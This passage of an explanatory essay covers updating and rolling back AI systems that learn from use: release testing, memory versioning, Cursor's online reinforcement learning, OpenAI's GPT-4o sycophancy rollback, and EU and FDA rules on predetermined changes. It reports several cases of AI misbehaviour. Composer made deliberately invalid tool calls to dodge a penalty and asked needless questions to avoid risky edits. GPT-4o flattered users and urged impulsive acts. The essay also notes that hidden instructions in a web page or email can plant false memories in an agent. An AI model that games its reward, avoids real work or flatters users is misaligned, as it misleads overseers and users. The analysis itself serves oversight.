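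If the update passes, the developer can release it to a small share of users. Suppose she serves 200 firms that each send 40 invoices a week, and the update spoils 1 invoice in 500. If the new version handles 5 per cent of the work, it processes 400 invoices a week, and the chance that it spoils at least one in the first week is 1 − 0.998^400, or about 55 per cent. A fault that affects only one firm is harder to find this way, because if she picks ten firms at random, there is a 95 per cent chance that the affected firm isn't among them. A small release would help little with the studio's private memory file, because 5 per cent of the studio's work is two invoices a week. It would be better for someone at the studio to read the changed notes.

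Monitoring continues after the full release and can reveal problems that the tests didn't cover, if someone notices and reports them. But it is slow when a problem's consequences take time to appear. If the hospital takes 30 days to reject an invoice, an assistant that updates every night will have changed 30 more times before the developer hears about the first fault. This makes the last step, rolling back, much harder.

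### Undoing an update after others have built on it

If the studio notices the missing word on Saturday, it can restore the old note. Three weeks later, other notes may depend on the mistake. For example, if the museum complained about the unexplained number on its invoice, the assistant may have written "Museum: put the PO number in small print." Restoring only the hospital's note would leave the museum's note in place, while restoring the whole file would remove it along with three weeks of correct notes, such as a new client's address.

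If the studio has kept a good record, it can find the sessions that loaded the faulty entry and reread everything written in them, which might take an afternoon. But it can't recall invoices that have already gone out.

The two-weight model shows why the same repair is harder in a network. Its initial weights, (1, 1), correctly give 2 for the input (1, 1) and 1 for the input (1, 0). One night, training on a false note that the answer for (1, 0) is 3 moves the weights to (3, 1), which also raises the answer for (1, 1) to 4. The next night, the developer trains the model on (1, 1) again, which lowers both weights equally until the answer is 2. The weights are now (2, 0), so the answer for (1, 0) is still wrong, at 2 instead of 1.

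When she discovers the false note, she could try subtracting the change it caused, which was +2 on the first weight. That would leave (0, 0), and both answers would be 0. The second night's training had partly compensated for the first night's error, so removing only the error leaves the compensation behind. A low-rank module can cause the same problem. The developer can detach it exactly, but modules she later trained with it attached may rely on it.

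Going back to (1, 1) fixes both answers but also removes anything else the model learned on the second night. To keep the later learning, the developer would have to return to the last good version and repeat each night's training without the false material. If each night's training takes two hours and she finds the fault after three weeks, repeating it takes 42 hours. The model may also have written some of the later practice invoices under the false rule, and it would have to write those again. The retrained model is a new version and needs its own tests.

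Rollback can also restore information the developer meant to delete. If she removed information about a client's allergy from the weights in March, the February version still contains it.

### Review and correction in memory products

Anthropic's dreaming performs the first two steps automatically for the memory file, because it keeps the old store and writes to a new one. Anthropic's *Dreams* explains that a failed or cancelled job leaves a partly written store. The developer should therefore check that the job finished before using the result. The job's transcript also remains available, so a reviewer can see what the model read before it merged two notes.

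Outside dreaming, every change to a note creates a new version. According to Anthropic's *Memory Versions*, the history records whether the note was created, changed or deleted, and whether a person, a program or an agent's session did it, but not why. For a note that dreaming rewrote, the history would presumably name the dreaming session, and the reviewer would have to read that session's transcript to trace the note back to Monday's conversation.

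Anthropic's *Using agent memory* says there is no single command for restoring an old version of a note, so the developer has to retrieve its text and write it back. As of June 2026, the guide said versions were kept for 30 days, although a note's most recent versions can last longer. That may be too short for the studio, since a lost reminder to check the PO number each quarter could go unnoticed for three months. Developers can export the history to keep it. They can also redact an old version, which removes its text but leaves a record of the change. The studio would need to do this if a client asked it to erase her medical information.

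The guide also warns that agents can write to an attached store by default. If an agent reads a web page or email containing hidden instructions, they could make it save a false note that agents rely on in later sessions. Anthropic recommends read-only access for any store that the agent doesn't need to change. Read-only access is also useful for regression tests, because the developer can give the assistant the same test invoices with the old store and then with the new one, without letting it save notes about the tests. She still has to choose the invoices and compare the results herself.

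The controls described in OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* mostly let users correct mistakes after ChatGPT has remembered them. A user can edit the memory summary or check the list of sources under an answer. The list may show which chat, file or email contributed to the answer, but both the list and the summary can be incomplete.

Deleting a fact takes more work than correcting it. The "Don't mention this again" option makes ChatGPT less likely to bring a subject up, but leaves the original source in place. To remove a saved fact, the user has to delete the memory, the chat it came from, and any copies in files or connected apps. If a user turns memory off and later turns it back on, ChatGPT may pick up the same details again from old chats.

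Few people would want to approve every overnight change to a personal assistant's memory, so correcting mistakes afterwards is a reasonable default for ChatGPT. Reviewing changes beforehand is more worthwhile for the studio, because a wrong rule about clients' invoices can cost it money before anyone notices.

### Cursor's frequent updates

Cursor, which makes a code editor, updates the weights of its coding models using data from people who are working with them. One of these models, Tab, suggests the next edit as a programmer types. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of its reward: 0.75 if the programmer accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the programmer rejects it, and 0 if the model suggests nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

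0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model therefore does best by making no suggestion whenever p is below 25 per cent. In Cursor's own test, the retrained Tab made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. If both figures are relative to the old model, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the improvement came from showing programmers fewer suggestions they didn't want.

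Cursor later applied a similar method to Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the process in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, converts the users' reactions into rewards and adjusts all the model's weights. It then runs several sets of tests for significant regressions, including CursorBench, which Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes as a benchmark of real-world software engineering. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version. The cycle takes about five hours.

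Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different groups of users. It reports that the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28 per cent more often, that dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent, and that the delay before a response fell by 10.3 per cent. Cursor was testing its own product, and without the starting rates or margins of error, it is hard to tell how much the first two changes matter.

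The model also found ways to exploit the reward. To read a file or run a command, Composer has to make a tool call in the correct format. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call, so Composer learned to avoid the penalty for failure by making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as bad examples. A benchmark that measures only completed tasks could easily miss this behaviour, because the model would probably have failed those tasks anyway.

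In the other, less obvious exploit, Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, because part of its reward depended on the edits it made. Asking a question was like staying silent under the simplified Tab reward, where silence scores 0 and so beats a suggestion with an expected score below 0. Asking is sometimes right, but nothing in the reward pushed the model back towards editing. Jackson and colleagues say the share of responses with edits would have dropped steeply if they hadn't caught the problem through monitoring and changed the reward.

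They argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live use than in a simulation, because real users are trying to get work done and will object, so each attempted exploit effectively becomes a bug report. This is plausible for a broken tool call but less convincing for unnecessary questions, which users can mistake for care.

The short cycle also conflicts with careful release. Cursor wants its training data to come from the current model or one very close to it, because training on older data makes it easier to push a behaviour too far. If it observed each version with a small group of users for a week before training the next, it could no longer update every five hours. But with updates that frequent, a programmer who finds a bug after a week may be reporting on a version that is already 33 versions old.

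### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update shows what can happen when users like a model's fault, in this case sycophancy. GPT-4o was then a main model in ChatGPT, and OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI's staff, not the model itself, designed, trained and approved the new version, but part of its reward came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it had learned partly from use.

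OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update made the model eager to please, so that it flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI thinks the cause may have been a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone. Together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The user ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because people can prefer an agreeable answer.

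The update had passed OpenAI's checks. Results on the standard test sets were generally good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive response from users.

That response was weak evidence that the model was safe to release. Training had rewarded the model for pleasing users, and the A/B test in effect measured whether it pleased them. The experts' impressions were more informative because the experts judged the model by a different standard.

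OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday, it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the unintended behavior, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Monitoring and rollback worked within days, but only after the update had reached everyone. Releasing the update over a week would have exposed fewer people.

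Restoring the weights also wouldn't remove memories ChatGPT had saved about users over that weekend. OpenAI says that memory can make sycophancy worse in some cases, although it has no evidence of a broad effect. If an assistant has saved memories, a complete rollback has to restore them as well as the weights.

Afterwards, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its approval process and promised to block releases over behaviour problems, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to testing by people and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before release. These changes are sensible for a company that had released five major GPT-4o updates in about a year, but they would be hard to apply to a model that changes every five hours, because experts couldn't spend long with each version.

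### The EU's rules on systems that keep learning

The EU AI Act has specific rules for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. The studio's billing assistant would probably not count as high-risk, but software that sorted the studio's job applications probably would. According to *Article 15* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the article applies from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by the product laws in Annex I.

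The rule, set out in the European Commission's *Article 15*, requires developers to do what they can to prevent feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence the data it later receives. Developers must also take suitable measures against any loops that remain. For example, the recruitment software might rank graduates of one university too highly, leading the studio to interview mostly those graduates, and then learn from the people the studio hired. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a legal analysis, treats such loops as one way the data a system receives can drift away from its original training data.

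The rule fits self-generated training well, since the system's outputs become its next training examples. It is less clear whether the rule applies to written memory. An agent that rereads its own notes has the same kind of loop, but the article doesn't specify whether adding a note counts as continuing to learn. The article also refers to biased outputs, which may not include a simple factual mistake, such as dropping a client's name from a saved rule.

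Under Article 43 of the Act, a high-risk system has to pass a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements, and needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". If every nightly update counted as one, the developer would need a new assessment every day. The European Commission's *Article 43* therefore exempts changes to a learning system and its performance if the developer determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law, has since amended Article 43, and the Commission's published wording doesn't yet include the amendments, so the details may have changed.

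For most of the uses in Annex III, including recruitment, the Act has developers carry out the assessment themselves, so a developer who wants permission for future changes also decides whether its plan for them is good enough. The Act requires monitoring after release, which artificialintelligenceact.eu presents as a way to deal more quickly with risks from systems that keep learning.

### Change plans for medical devices in the US

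The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a similar idea for medical devices, called a predetermined change control plan. A manufacturer submits the plan with the device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can later make the planned changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan. Congress added these plans to the law in December 2022, and the FDA finalised its guidance on them for devices that use AI in December 2024.

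The plan has three parts. The first describes the changes, the second explains how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and the third assesses their benefits and risks. For software that finds fractures in X-ray images, the plan might allow retraining when a hospital buys a new type of scanner. It would specify which images the manufacturer will collect, how accurate the new version must be on both old and new scanners, and what happens if the new version fails.

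The guidance recommends that changes be limited in number, specific, and testable by the manufacturer. It allows software to make changes automatically, as long as the device stays within its intended use. Retraining a fracture detector for another scanner fits these conditions easily, but an assistant that can learn any rule its users mention fits them much less well.

### Specifying a self-written change in advance

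The EU exemption for "pre-determined" changes seems to let a developer specify a range of changes and a method for making them, without knowing the content of each change. The European Commission's *Recital 128*, which helps to explain the Act, describes the exempt changes as a system "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". The exemption would have almost no use if developers had to know the content of each change, because they could then teach it to the system before release. For example, nobody at the studio knew about the hospital's invoice rule before 5 October, so nobody could have put it in a plan.

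For the studio, such a plan could allow the assistant to learn invoice formats from employees' instructions, limit each format to one named client, and forbid the assistant from ever changing fees. With written memory, ordinary software can enforce part of this. It could reject any format entry that doesn't name a client, which would have stopped Friday's faulty merge before anyone ran a test.

The effects of training the weights are harder to confine. The developer can restrict the practice invoices to one client, but can't assume that the training will affect only that client's work. The plan then has to rely on test scores, so it will miss any problem the tests don't detect. OpenAI's GPT-4o update would have satisfied a plan based on the measures the company was using at the time.

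A plan also needs a limit on the total change. Suppose the plan lets accuracy on the school's invoices fall by up to half a percentage point per update, compared with the night before. After 30 updates, accuracy could be 15 points lower without any update breaking the rule. A limit measured from the version in the original assessment would prevent this.
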